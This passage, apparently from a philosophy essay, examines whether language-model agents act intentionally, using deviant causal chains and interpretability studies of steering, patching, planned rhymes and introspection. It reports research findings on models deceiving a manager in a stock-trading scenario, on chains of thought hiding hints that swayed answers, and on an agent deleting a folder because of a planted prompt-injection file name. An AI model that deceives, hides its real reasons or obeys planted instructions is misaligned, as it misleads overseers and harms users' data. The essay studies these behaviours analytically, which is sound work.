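Many language-model agents also store goals and plans, but as ordinary sentences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the program around the model gives these sentences their functional roles by specifying how the model processes them. This is only partly true of the agents in Smallville. The model itself scores the importance of each memory and helps select the relevant ones, and no programmer has specified how a sentence about a party should affect the plan the model writes.

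Suppose a language-model agent keeps a file that reads, "First copy old_exports to the backup drive, then delete it." A BDI program with this plan would not reach the deletion until the copying had succeeded. A language model might follow the plan, or it might read the file and immediately write the delete command, and in the usual design nothing in the surrounding software would stop it. Even if the agent copies the folder first, the written plan may not be the reason, since training might have made the model cautious enough to do so anyway. Only an experiment can show whether the file affected the command.

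Written plans may also lack the stability that Bratman required. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, says that current agents can revise plans, call tools and check their progress over long tasks, but that a language model may reason fluently without durable commitments. *Agents and Philosophy* likewise describes language models as revising their plans opportunistically. Ferreira's paper is theoretical and the survey cites no measurements, so neither establishes how often this happens. A change of plan doesn't prove a lack of commitment, since Rosie changes plans too, but Rosie's designers have specified which discoveries make it reconsider its plan. A language model might reconsider its plan after any change in the text, including a change of wording that is irrelevant to the task.

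Ferreira adds that even a durable intention does not determine when the agent should act on it. BDI programmers decide this in advance by giving each plan a triggering event. In a language-model agent, the timing usually depends on how the model responds to the text in its context.

Developers could restore some of the missing specification by making the software reject any tool call that is not the next step of the stored plan. The agent could then never delete the folder before copying it. But the plan would only filter the model's commands, and the model might still have written the delete command for some reason other than the plan.

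In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) proposes numerical measures of how far an agent's behavior is intentional, and uses them after an accident to help decide who is responsible. Such measures could apply even to systems that have no stored intentions to inspect. However, they would not identify the state that produced a command, so they would leave Davidson's Challenge unanswered.

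## Testing whether an internal state causes an output

Programmers can read a BDI agent's stored intentions directly, but a language model has no such store, so researchers must find a candidate state among its activations and then show that it affects the output. They often look for candidates with a probe, such as the program that read the Othello board. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the text or the task from a model's activations.

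A probe could read the goal of freeing disk space from the activations of the system that deleted "old_exports", and be right in 99 runs out of 100, even if the goal played no part in the deletion. The administrator's instruction is in the prompt, and a network that has processed a sentence about disk space will probably carry information about disk space even if nothing later uses it. Perhaps the model wrote the command because training left it with a tendency to delete any folder with "old" in its name. The goal would then be like Larry's desire for soda, which he had but did not act on. To find out whether the goal mattered, researchers have to change the internal state, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes.

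### Ablation, patching and steering

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a state. A researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the output. She then runs it again on the same prompt, but at a chosen layer and token she sets the pattern to zero, or to its average value across many unrelated prompts. If the model no longer writes the delete command, the pattern was needed for this output. If the model still writes the command, the pattern was not needed, but it may still have been a cause in the first run, as with the administrator's two instructions, while something else produced the command in the second. The researcher also has to check that the model's other abilities survive. If it can no longer write any command, she has learned only that the ablation damaged the model.

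Patching copies a state from one run into another:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks it to free up disk space, and store its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt that asks only for a report on disk space. The model lists the folders and deletes nothing.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite the activations at one place in the network with those from the first run.

If the model now writes a delete command, the copied state was enough to produce the command in that context. Copying the second run's state into the first tests whether the first run's state was needed.

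Steering adds a pattern to the activations while the model is running. A common way to obtain the pattern is to average the activations over many prompts that have some property, and subtract the average over prompts that lack it. The researcher then adds the difference to the activations h, multiplied by a chosen strength m:

h′ = h + m · (average with the property − average without it)

If adding a "free up space" pattern makes the model delete folders when nobody has asked it to, the pattern is enough to produce deletions in that context and at that strength.

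An internal state can be needed for an output but not be enough to produce it, as a match may be needed to light a fire but can't light it without oxygen. A state can also be enough by itself but not needed, because another state would produce the same output. For example, if the goal of freeing space and the privacy rule would each have produced the deletion alone, the deletion would still happen after ablating either one.

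### A state that some outputs use and others do not

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a real case in which a model carries information that a particular output does not depend on. They wanted to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it never does. For this they developed the Jacobian lens, which calculates, for each layer ℓ of the network:

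J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here, h_ℓ(t) denotes the activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final(t′) denotes the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in h_ℓ(t) would change h_final(t′). J(ℓ) averages this derivative over token positions and a thousand prompts, which separates a general tendency to bring up a word from the peculiarities of one prompt. Multiplying a model's activations at layer ℓ by J(ℓ) and applying the network's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, now or later.

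The researchers also swapped one concept for another by exchanging the strengths of the two corresponding patterns. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of consciousness inspired the work, and their colleagues describe one such experiment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. While Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed the concept "Spanish". After the researchers replaced it with "French", the model named French as the language of the passage, gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello", and gave "Franc" as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

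A probe for "Spanish" would have been right about this model all along. The pattern affected the model's answers to questions about the language, but the model could continue the text without it, so it must have used other information about the language. A test therefore has to show that a state affects the specific output being explained. In the case of the deleted folder, a pattern that represents the goal of freeing space might determine what the system writes when someone asks what it is doing, while the delete command depends on something else.

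The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. It also averages over many contexts, so a word can appear in its list without the concept affecting the output at hand. The swap shows whether the concept has that effect. In a broader test, the researchers entirely suppressed the most active of these patterns, and the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

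### Planned rhymes

The rhyming experiments that Williams used to look for intentions in language models test for a state that represents a future output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model's second line compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit. The researchers expected to find that the model improvised, writing most of the line without planning its ending and looking for a rhyme only at the last word.

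To trace the model's actual route to its output, the researchers built a replacement model that approximates the original using about 30 million features, which are patterns that are easier to interpret. In the replacement, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, and they contributed to the choice of that line's last word. Because the replacement is only an approximation, the researchers treated this as a hypothesis and tested it by intervening in the original model.

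When the "rabbit" features were suppressed at the line break, the model tended to end the line with "habit". The features were therefore needed for "rabbit" but not for a rhyme. Suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while adding a "green" feature found in another poem made "green" a likely last word. Of the tokens tested, this worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end its line with that word in 70 percent of cases, even when this broke the rhyme. For example, after a first line ending in "light", the altered model wrote a line ending in "green".

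The features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal, and suppressing them led the model to use a different construction that suited "habit". The model therefore wrote toward an ending that it already represented. This is better evidence of something like a plan than an effect on the last word alone would be, because a state that only raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line would have left the earlier words unchanged.

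Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed such features in the other poems or the model does not always plan. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from these successes.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the result because Claude is proprietary. They tested 23 models with publicly available weights and 1 to 32 billion parameters. They grouped words into ten rhyme families and generated 105 first lines for each. They used 85 of these to calculate steering patterns, such as the average difference between lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", and tested the patterns on the other 20. They added the pattern at one token near the end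 of the first line. Most of the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the right one.

Maar and colleagues tested whether steering changed the whole second line or only its ending by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the models fill in that word again. Even without the first line, the models still tended to choose a word from the new rhyme family, because the rest of the second line led up to it. Steering also changed earlier words in answers to questions. When the researchers steered a model toward an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

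They then used patching to find how the information travels in one of the models, Gemma2 9B. They steered the model, stored the resulting activations of two attention heads, which are components that move information from one token to another, and copied these into a run without steering. For each of four couplets they measured how far the scores moved from the unsteered completion toward the steered one:

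share recovered = (patched − unsteered) / (steered − unsteered)

Each term in this formula is the difference in score between the first tokens of the two completions. The two heads recovered between 59 and 93 percent of the effect, so in these couplets they were nearly enough to pass on the effect of steering. This does not show that they were needed, which a researcher could test by steering the model while holding the two heads at their unsteered values.

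These results make it unlikely that only Claude plans rhymes, but they may have another explanation. In most of the models, steering worked mainly on the last word of the first line. Adding a pattern there may change how the model represents the sound of that word, rather than a plan for the next line. Similarly, a person who mishears "pain" as "sick" will plan a line ending in "trick" in the usual way, because only what she heard has changed. This explanation is less plausible for the results at the line break, which were strong only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and for the results from Claude, where the researchers changed a particular word rather than a sound.

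### What a later report shows about an earlier state

A simpler way to find out what someone intended is to ask them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Claude models' answers to such a question depend on any earlier state. He gave a model an ordinary sentence and asked for the first word the sentence brought to mind, but filled in the model's reply himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

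In the crucial condition, he repeated this but also steered the model with a pattern for "bread" while it processed the sentence, before the forced reply. He had obtained the pattern by recording the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for other words. With this steering, the model often answered that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up an explanation of why the word had come to mind.

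Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word, and measured how often the model disowned the word. For comparison, he ran it with no added pattern and with the pattern for some other word. He also tried adding the matching pattern after the forced reply, while the model was processing the question about whether it had meant the word. This did not have a similar effect, though it should have if the pattern merely made the model more likely to approve of bread. The timing suggests that the model's answer depended on whether a matching state had come before the word.

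The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in many other models. It appeared only when Lindsey added the pattern within a certain range of layers, and the layer that worked best in his other experiments did not work in this one. He used only one or a few prompt wordings per experiment, and he describes models' awareness of their own states as highly unreliable.

Even where the effect is robust, it does not show that a model can tell whether an intention caused its output. Lindsey had written "bread" himself, so the state he added could not have caused it. The model accepted the word as intended because a matching state came first. The difference between an intention that comes before an action and one that causes it is central to the causal theory. For example, a woman might be about to raise her arm when somebody else lifts it, and then say that she raised it. Her report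 depends on a real intention but is wrong about what the intention did.

It is also unclear whether the earlier state was an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model may check how likely the word was, given its earlier activations, which would be a check on a prediction. He calls such predictions "intentions" because the model's prediction of the assistant's next word normally determines what the assistant says. But a prediction, like a belief, is supposed to fit what happens, and its usual effect on the output may not also make it an intention.

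In Lindsey's experiment, the report at least had an earlier state to depend on, but sometimes no such state exists. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint, the independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) uses the term "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. He told two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Later he asked which one they had chosen.

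The models named an option, but their answers over many runs were spread across all ten. The text before the question was the same in every run, and a model's state depends only on its weights and the text so far, so the state was the same too. Before the question, therefore, one run could not have contained a choice of 3 while another contained a choice of 7. The difference arose only when the software sampled the tokens of the final answer.

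In Shkolnikov's comparison condition, the text itself stated which option was the secret choice, and the models gave about 99.9 percent of their answer probability to that option. In a variant that asked for the value behind the option, they answered correctly in all 160 cases. Since the models could reliably report a choice when there was one, it is unlikely that they had made the same secret choice every time and were bad at reporting it. Once a model had named an option and this answer had become part of the text, later answers agreed with it in about 99 percent of cases. A commitment therefore existed after the first answer, but this does not show that it existed before.

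A system's explanations of its actions raise the same problem. If the administrator asks the system after the deletion why it removed the folder, the model computes its answer from text that now includes the deletion. "To free up space" may be a plausible interpretation of that text, and the model could give this answer even if the goal had played no part in the deletion. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it instead described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

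Shkolnikov does not rule out that language models sometimes commit themselves in advance, and the rhyming experiments suggest that they sometimes do. Those experiments are better evidence than a model's own report because the researchers changed the model's internal state before it wrote the line.

### Whether written reasoning names the cause

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it avoids part of this problem, but it may leave out what affected the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favours option B. If the answer changes to B, the hint caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Unlike patching or steering, this test changes the prompt rather than intervening directly on the activations.

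The best-known results come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested two models with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. When further training taught a model to exploit such hints, it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

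Young applied the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs in all. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for reasoning models in general. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was 53.9 percent for sycophancy hints, which exploit a tendency to agree with the user.

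Some of the variation comes from the measurement. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Using a keyword search, he also found that about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. He suggests that the models recognize the influence and suppress it. But a final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, so the hint can be missing without having been suppressed.

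A newer study tests models in a situation closer to that of an agent with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each of 5,000 prompts also contained evidence of the user's views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the view. Its wording was the same in both places.

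The researchers checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to adapt the answer to the user's view, since merely mentioning the evidence was not enough. Among answers that matched the user's view, such a decision appeared less often in the reasoning of all 15 models when the evidence came from a tool result than when it came from the user's message. It also appeared less often when the view had to be inferred. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The system that deleted the folder also got its information from a tool, as a listing. If something in that listing had influenced the deletion, the system's reasoning would have been less likely to show this than if the administrator had written the same thing in her request.

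In this study, an answer can match the user's view without the evidence having caused it, a problem that the tests with hints mostly avoid. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the same model took no firm position when the evidence was absent, but this does not establish what caused each answer.

These rates also don't show whether the chain of thought caused the answer, as Gema and colleagues say of their own measure. A model might accurately name the hint in a sentence that had no effect on what followed, or leave the hint out and still depend heavily on the reasoning it did write. To find out, researchers have to alter the text. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues truncated chains of thought, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely by task. For the deleted folder,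 the corresponding test is to replace the sentence saying that "old_exports" looks like leftover output with one saying that it looks like somebody's only copy. If the model still deletes the folder, it did not need the original sentence to write the command, but, as with ablation, that sentence may still have been a cause in the first run.

### Misleading answers without a motive to mislead

Deferred commitment is the first of four errors that Shkolnikov finds in research on deception by language models. In each of the other three, researchers see that a model wrote something misleading and infer a cause that the evidence does not support.

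Shkolnikov uses the term "selection misattribution" for treating an output as what the model favoured when the software happened to draw a token with a lower score. He showed two models, Gemma and Qwen, a log with seven warnings and asked whether it contained more than five. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, even though the models sometimes gave the true answer a higher score. When a false answer had the lower score, a causal theorist looking for the reason behind it might find only a random draw.

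Utility misattribution is an error at the next step. A model may favour a false answer because it is mistaken, not because of any advantage in misleading someone. To test whether that advantage influences the answer, Shkolnikov adapted a well-known scenario in which a model plays a stock trader who has acted on inside information and must report to a manager. The manager already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other, where a denial could deceive her. The preference for denial was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not know. This is evidence that the manager's knowledge affected the answer, but the size of the effect depended on how the question was phrased. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive phrasing, and 8 and 1 with negative phrasing.

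The last error, emergence misattribution, is to assume that a deceptive strategy originated in the model when it came from the prompt or the training data. Shkolnikov compared a prompt that gave the trader a goal and a motive for concealment with one that also explained how to conceal the source. The explanation raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, so the models adopted the strategy less reliably without the instructions.

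Shkolnikov defines agency as behavior driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself, and compares this with Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it. The comparison supports his definition less than he wants, because Davidson requires only that the reason cause the action. The reason can come from someone else, as the waiter's does. Emergence misattribution therefore matters for deciding whom to blame for a deception, but it doesn't prevent an output from being an action on the causal theory. The other three errors do affect whether an output counts as an action, because each involves crediting a reason with an effect that something else may have produced.

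### Unnatural states and doubtful labels

All experiments that alter activations face the objection that they put a network into states it would never reach by itself. If a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and her arm rises, we learn that activity in that area can raise her arm, but not that it does so when she waves to a friend. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, had to activate the relevant features at six times their natural strength to make Claude 3.5 Haiku give synonyms instead of opposites. In his study of introspection, Lindsey concedes that models never encounter added activation patterns in training, and that his results may therefore misrepresent what they do in ordinary use.

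The objection is strongest against steering that adds something foreign to the context, such as "green" in a poem about moonlight. It is weaker when researchers suppress a state that arose naturally and the output changes in a specific way. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a sensible line ending in "habit", which is hard to explain as damage to the network. The objection still partly applies to patching, which uses activations from real runs but inserts a state from one prompt into a run on another. The best evidence comes from agreement among several methods, together with controls that intervene at the wrong place or time, as when Lindsey added the pattern after the forced reply.

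A second objection is that a pattern may not represent what its label suggests. Researchers name a feature by looking at texts in which it is active, or by recalling how they obtained it, and either method can mislead them. Lindsey and colleagues present a line ending in "hare" as a success for the "rabbit" feature, so perhaps the feature represents a kind of animal rather than a word. This kind of error is harmless in a poem but could matter a great deal in an agent. A pattern labelled "free up space" might really represent large folders, or the kind of conversation in which people clean up disks. Adding it could still lead to deletions, in which case the experiment would have identified a cause of the deletions that is not a goal.

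Researchers can test whether they have labeled an internal state correctly by checking whether it combines with other information as the label predicts. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". They then replaced the features for Texas with features for California, taken from a prompt about Oakland, and it answered "Sacramento". If the California features had stood only for words related to California, "Los Angeles" would have been as good an answer. The swap from Spanish to French passes a similar test, since it changed both the greeting and the currency. None of these studies tested a goal such as freeing space as thoroughly.

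Showing that an internal state is needed for an output, or enough to produce it, doesn't show that the state causes the output in the right way. Suppose a network issues a command to delete a folder, and researchers label one of its internal patterns as the goal of freeing disk space. Ablating the pattern stops the deletion, patching it into another run produces one, and every check supports the label. The pattern is then a cause of the command, and its content fits the command. But the network might use the goal to compare the folders and pick the one whose removal frees the most space, or the goal might simply raise the score of the word "delete" after any folder listing, whether or not deleting that folder would free anything. On this prompt, ablation and patching would give the same results in both cases. Steering, in which a researcher adds the goal from outside, may itself produce the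 command through a deviant causal chain.

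## Kinds of deviant causal chain and their counterparts in AI agents

Philosophers classify deviant causal chains by where they go wrong, and a hypothetical case involving the disk-space agent can illustrate each kind. In every case, the agent has the goal of freeing space and the folder "old_exports" ends up deleted. The cases assume, for the sake of argument, that the agent has states that can serve as reasons.

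### Basic and consequential deviance

Basic deviance arises between the mental state and the basic action. The standard case is Davidson's climber, whose grip loosens because his wish to be rid of the man on his rope unnerves him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the movement would have been a basic action if the chain had not been deviant. As it is, he has not acted at all. The problem remains even if the climber also intends to let go. Keil points out in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that the climber might form a proximal intention, an intention to let go now, and only then lose control of his hands.

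In the AI counterpart, suppose the pattern of activations that represents the goal of freeing space becomes so strong that it disrupts the rest of the network's computation. The model is writing a harmless command to list the contents of "old_exports" when its output breaks into fragments. One fragment happens to be a valid command to delete the folder, and the software runs it. The goal caused a deletion that served it, but the system did not issue the command intentionally, just as the climber did not let go intentionally.

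In consequential deviance, the agent does something intentionally, but the wanted result then comes about in the wrong way. In an example Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired the gun intentionally and wanted his victim dead, but he did not kill him intentionally. In Roderick Chisholm's example, a nephew plans to kill his uncle for an inheritance. While driving to his uncle's house, he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

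A small change in a story can change the kind of deviance. *Deviant causal chains and causal processes* (2005), a chapter of the book *Action*, gives a version in which the nephew's desire to kill his uncle agitates him so much that he loses control of the car. His swerve is then like the loosening of the climber's grip.

A chain can go wrong inside the agent's body and still be the same kind of case as the wild pigs. Keil cites Ralf Stoecker's example of a man who tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with a useless substance. He does it so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, which cures him. This is the same kind of case because the chain goes wrong only after he has performed the injection.

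For an AI system, the corresponding line is the writing of the command, even if the events that follow also happen inside the computer. Suppose the system writes a correct command to delete the folder "old_exports", but the software rejects it because the system lacks permission. Logging the error message fills the disk, which triggers an automatic clean-up that deletes the folder. The system wrote the command intentionally, but the command led to the deletion only in the way that the gunshot led to the victim's death.

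### Mistaken beliefs and second agents

In tertiary deviance, Alfred Mele's term, the agent reaches the goal through a mistaken belief. Suppose a killer learns that his target, a duke, will wear a red mask to a ball. In the dim light he mistakes a green mask for a red one and shoots the man wearing it. The man is the duke, who has changed masks. Christoph Lumer notes that "deviant causal chain" is a misnomer for such cases. The killer's intention causes his movement, and the movement causes the death, in the usual way, and only his belief is wrong.

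The AI counterpart also needs two errors that cancel out. Suppose the system aims to delete the largest folder on the disk, which an out-of-date listing gives as "old_reports". The system confuses this name with "old_exports" and writes a command to delete that folder instead. But "old_exports" has grown since the listing was made and is now the largest. The system has deleted the largest folder, as it aimed to, but only by luck.

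A heteromesial chain passes through another agent on its way from intention to movement. The term is John Bishop's. In the best-known example, from Christopher Peacocke, a neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions from his brain and decides, on a particular occasion, to produce exactly the nerve impulses needed to carry them out. The man's body does what he intended, but whether it moves is up to the neurophysiologist. Buckareff reports in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that Myles Brand thought all heteromesial chains undermine the agency of the person who had the intention, while Bishop allowed exceptions.

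Suppose a second model monitors the disk-space system's chain of thought and, on reading that the system is about to delete "old_exports", inserts the delete command into the system's output. If the monitor instead deleted the folder with its own tools, it would be more like someone who overhears a plan and carries it out first. The faulty logging tool in the BDI program also ran a command before the program could execute it. But the tool had no aims of its own, so that chain was deviant without being heteromesial.

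### Failure, luck and side effects

When something unforeseen interferes with an action, the action may fail, as when the software rejects the command. The agent may also notice the problem and adjust. If the model reads the error message, obtains permission and then deletes the folder, it has deleted the folder intentionally. Keil says that a deviant chain develops only if the wanted result comes about in a way the agent did not plan or foresee, and the agent could not fit the incident into the plan.

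AI agents can often adjust after a command fails, but a response after the deletion comes too late. If the system finds that the clean-up has removed the folder and reports that it has freed 40 gigabytes, the report does not make the clean-up intentional. Keil makes the same point about people who greet a freak success with "So be it". They accept the result afterwards, so their acceptance cannot have helped cause it.

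Some luck is compatible with acting intentionally. In an example from Carl Ginet, a footballer kicks the ball hard at the goal, and the goalkeeper deflects it slightly but not enough to keep it out. The player still scored intentionally. Ginet's only condition is that "one must not be too lucky", which leaves the limit vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* suggests that a success due more to luck than skill may be neither intentional nor unintentional. An AI counterpart of the goalkeeper's touch would be a brief network fault that interrupts the deletion before the software automatically retries and succeeds.

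Deviant causal chains are puzzling because the result exactly matches the agent's reason, whereas a side effect does not. In *Freedom to Act*, Davidson imagines paying at a Paris newsstand with a drachma instead of a franc. He puts down a coin intentionally but a drachma unintentionally, which is not puzzling because he had no wish to pay in drachmas. The loss of the colleague's survey data was the same sort of side effect.

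### Whether the executing software is a limb or a second agent

Other software runs a language model's commands, and Buckareff's comparison of two brain implants bears on whether this makes every tool call part of a heteromesial chain. The first implant is a prosthetic that replaces damaged pathways and so enables a man to make decisions. The decisions are his own because the prosthetic has no intentions and functions as part of him. The second implant carries out the man's intentions only when they agree with those of the surgeon who designed it. Buckareff thinks that this implant undermines the man's agency, even though it is not an agent, because it implements the surgeon's intentions by proxy.

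Software that runs every well-formed command is like the prosthetic. If developers add a filter that blocks certain commands, the filter resembles the surgeon's implant, since it lets through only what agrees with the developers' wishes. This doesn't seem to make every permitted command deviant, because then nobody could intentionally withdraw money from a cash machine that enforces a daily limit. It seems better to distinguish between blocking an action and producing it. In Peacocke's example, the man's body moves only if the neurophysiologist moves it, whereas a filter just stops some of the commands the system has already issued.

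The answer is less clear when one language model writes a plan and another carries it out. Bishop thought the movement would still be wholly up to the neurophysiologist even if he had a general policy of matching the man's intentions. Buckareff is more lenient about helpers who have pledged to further a person's goals regardless of their own. He compares them to the prosthetic and says that they share responsibility for the result. On his view, a model that carries out every plan it receives would be like a limb, while one that weighs each plan against other goals would be like a second agent. Developers could test which kind a model is by giving it plans that conflict with its other instructions.

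In *Causal Deviance in Brain–Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, Yashin (2025) finds a similar problem for people who control a computer through their brain activity. He compares two interfaces that occasionally malfunction for reasons outside the user. He argues that only one case involves deviance, because deviance depends on the boundaries of the system that enables the user to act.

The boundary also affects which kind of deviance a fault can cause. If users must first perform a mental action, such as imagining a movement, a fault in the interface comes after the basic action and can cause only consequential deviance. But one paralysed patient reported that she controlled a robotic arm "automatically", without intermediate mental commands. If she moved it as directly as other people move their own arms, a fault in the interface could cause basic deviance. Yashin concedes that the evidence for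 such direct control consists of users' reports. A language model's command exists as text before any software runs it, which is a reason to count the software as coming after the basic action.

### Steering and planted instructions

Another agent can also interfere earlier, by changing the states that lead to a command. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic about free will, imagined that just before Plum starts to deliberate about whether to murder Ms. White, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, which ensures that he will decide to kill her. Pereboom thinks that Plum acts but does not act freely. Buckareff argues that Plum does not even make the decision intentionally, because the causal chain between his intention to make up his mind and his decision passes through the neuroscientists' intentions.

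Buckareff requires that an exercise of agency begin with an intention the agent acquires in response to reasons, and that the agent guide the process until the intention succeeds. Plum acquires the intention to make up his mind, but the neuroscientists guide what follows. The neuroscientists need not share Plum's intention. If Maria intends to donate to Oxfam, and a neuroscientist intervenes to ensure she donates to some famine charity or other, the chain is still heteromesial. Pereboom points out that news of the home team's defeat can also make people more selfish without destroying their agency. Buckareff replies that people who hear such news are responding to their surroundings, and that nobody is intervening to guarantee a particular decision.

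Steering a language model resembles pressing the neuroscientists' button. Suppose a researcher adds a "free up space" pattern to the model's activations to make it delete a folder, and can count on the result. If Buckareff is right, the deletion is not the system's intentional action, even if the pattern represents a real goal. But a hardware fault could in principle add the same numbers to the activations. The network would then compute the same command by the same steps, with no second agent involved. Pereboom similarly argues that Plum would still lack responsibility if the manipulator were a machine that nobody had designed. Buckareff can answer that adding any outside cause of this sort changes the type of process. But then the manipulator's intentions matter less than Buckareff's argument suggests.

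An attacker can also plant an instruction in text that the model will process. Suppose the folder listing contains a file named "admin_says_delete_old_exports", so the model writes the delete command. This is more like deceiving someone with a forged letter. The person who obeys the letter acts intentionally, but on a false belief and, like the waiter, for a reason that came from someone else. The model could also question or ignore the instruction.

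Suppose instead that the attacker plants a meaningless string of characters that reliably makes the model write a delete command. Like the file name, the string is part of the text, but its effect is closer to the button's. The difference depends on whether the interference gives the system something it can treat as a reason, not on whether it comes through text or activations.

Training is harder to classify because developers deliberately shape a model's tendencies but do not intervene in each decision. In another of Pereboom's cases, neuroscientists create Plum and program him to reason selfishly but never manipulate him directly. Buckareff limits his argument to direct manipulation and says he is unsure how best to respond to cases like this one.

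### Leaving "the right way" to science

All of these verdicts rest on intuition, and a definition would have to explain what makes a chain deviant. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the chain must roughly match the agent's practical reasoning. The gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire a bullet that would hit and kill his victim, so a death caused by a stampede does not match his reasoning. Davidson was unsure whether such a proposal could deal with external chains like the stampede. But he thought the problem of internal chains insurmountable, because Armstrong would still have to say how beliefs and desires must interact to produce the action.

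Davidson also had a more general reason for pessimism. A complete list of the conditions under which reasons lead to an intentional action would amount to a law that whenever these conditions hold, the person performs an intentional action of a certain type. Such a law would not need to mention causes. In a passage that Keil quotes, Davidson calls unavoidable mention of causality "a cloak for ignorance", since we appeal to causes when we lack detailed laws. But he held that no strict laws connect mental states with physical events. We attribute a belief or desire by making sense of the person's attitudes as a whole, and more things can interfere between an attitude and an action than anyone could list.

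Alvin Goldman was less troubled. He agreed that wants and beliefs cause intentional actions in a characteristic way, but thought it unfair to expect a philosophical analysis to describe it, since doing so would require extensive knowledge of the nervous system. Armstrong made a similar suggestion by comparing people with computers. A computer may produce an output because its internal processes have become disorganized, rather than through standard computing practices, and our mental mechanisms can malfunction too.

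Keil objects that nature contains no division between normal and deviant chains. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of medicines, which differ from the main effects only in being unwanted. The climber's body obeys the same laws of nature as everyone else's, and his practical reasoning worked properly. Neurophysiologists would have no reason to single out what happened in his nerves unless somebody had already judged that he did not let go intentionally. Even then, they might find that cases like his have nothing physical in common.

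Mele suggests that the fault lies in the climber's motor control system. He imagines agents whose motor control shuts down whenever something interferes with its normal guidance of a movement, so that nervousness could never produce an action. He leaves open whether humans work like this. Keil allows that science might identify basic deviance in a similar way, but not the deviance in the wild pigs case, where the gunman's brain and body work normally. He therefore considers consequential deviance the harder problem, while Davidson and many others think basic deviance is harder.

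For an AI system, Armstrong's comparison is literally true, but it does not settle what counts as a malfunction. Unlike a BDI program, a trained network has no specification of how it should get from a goal to a command. In the garbled-output case, the computer performs every addition and multiplication correctly, and the same weights produce both the fragments and the model's most sensible commands.

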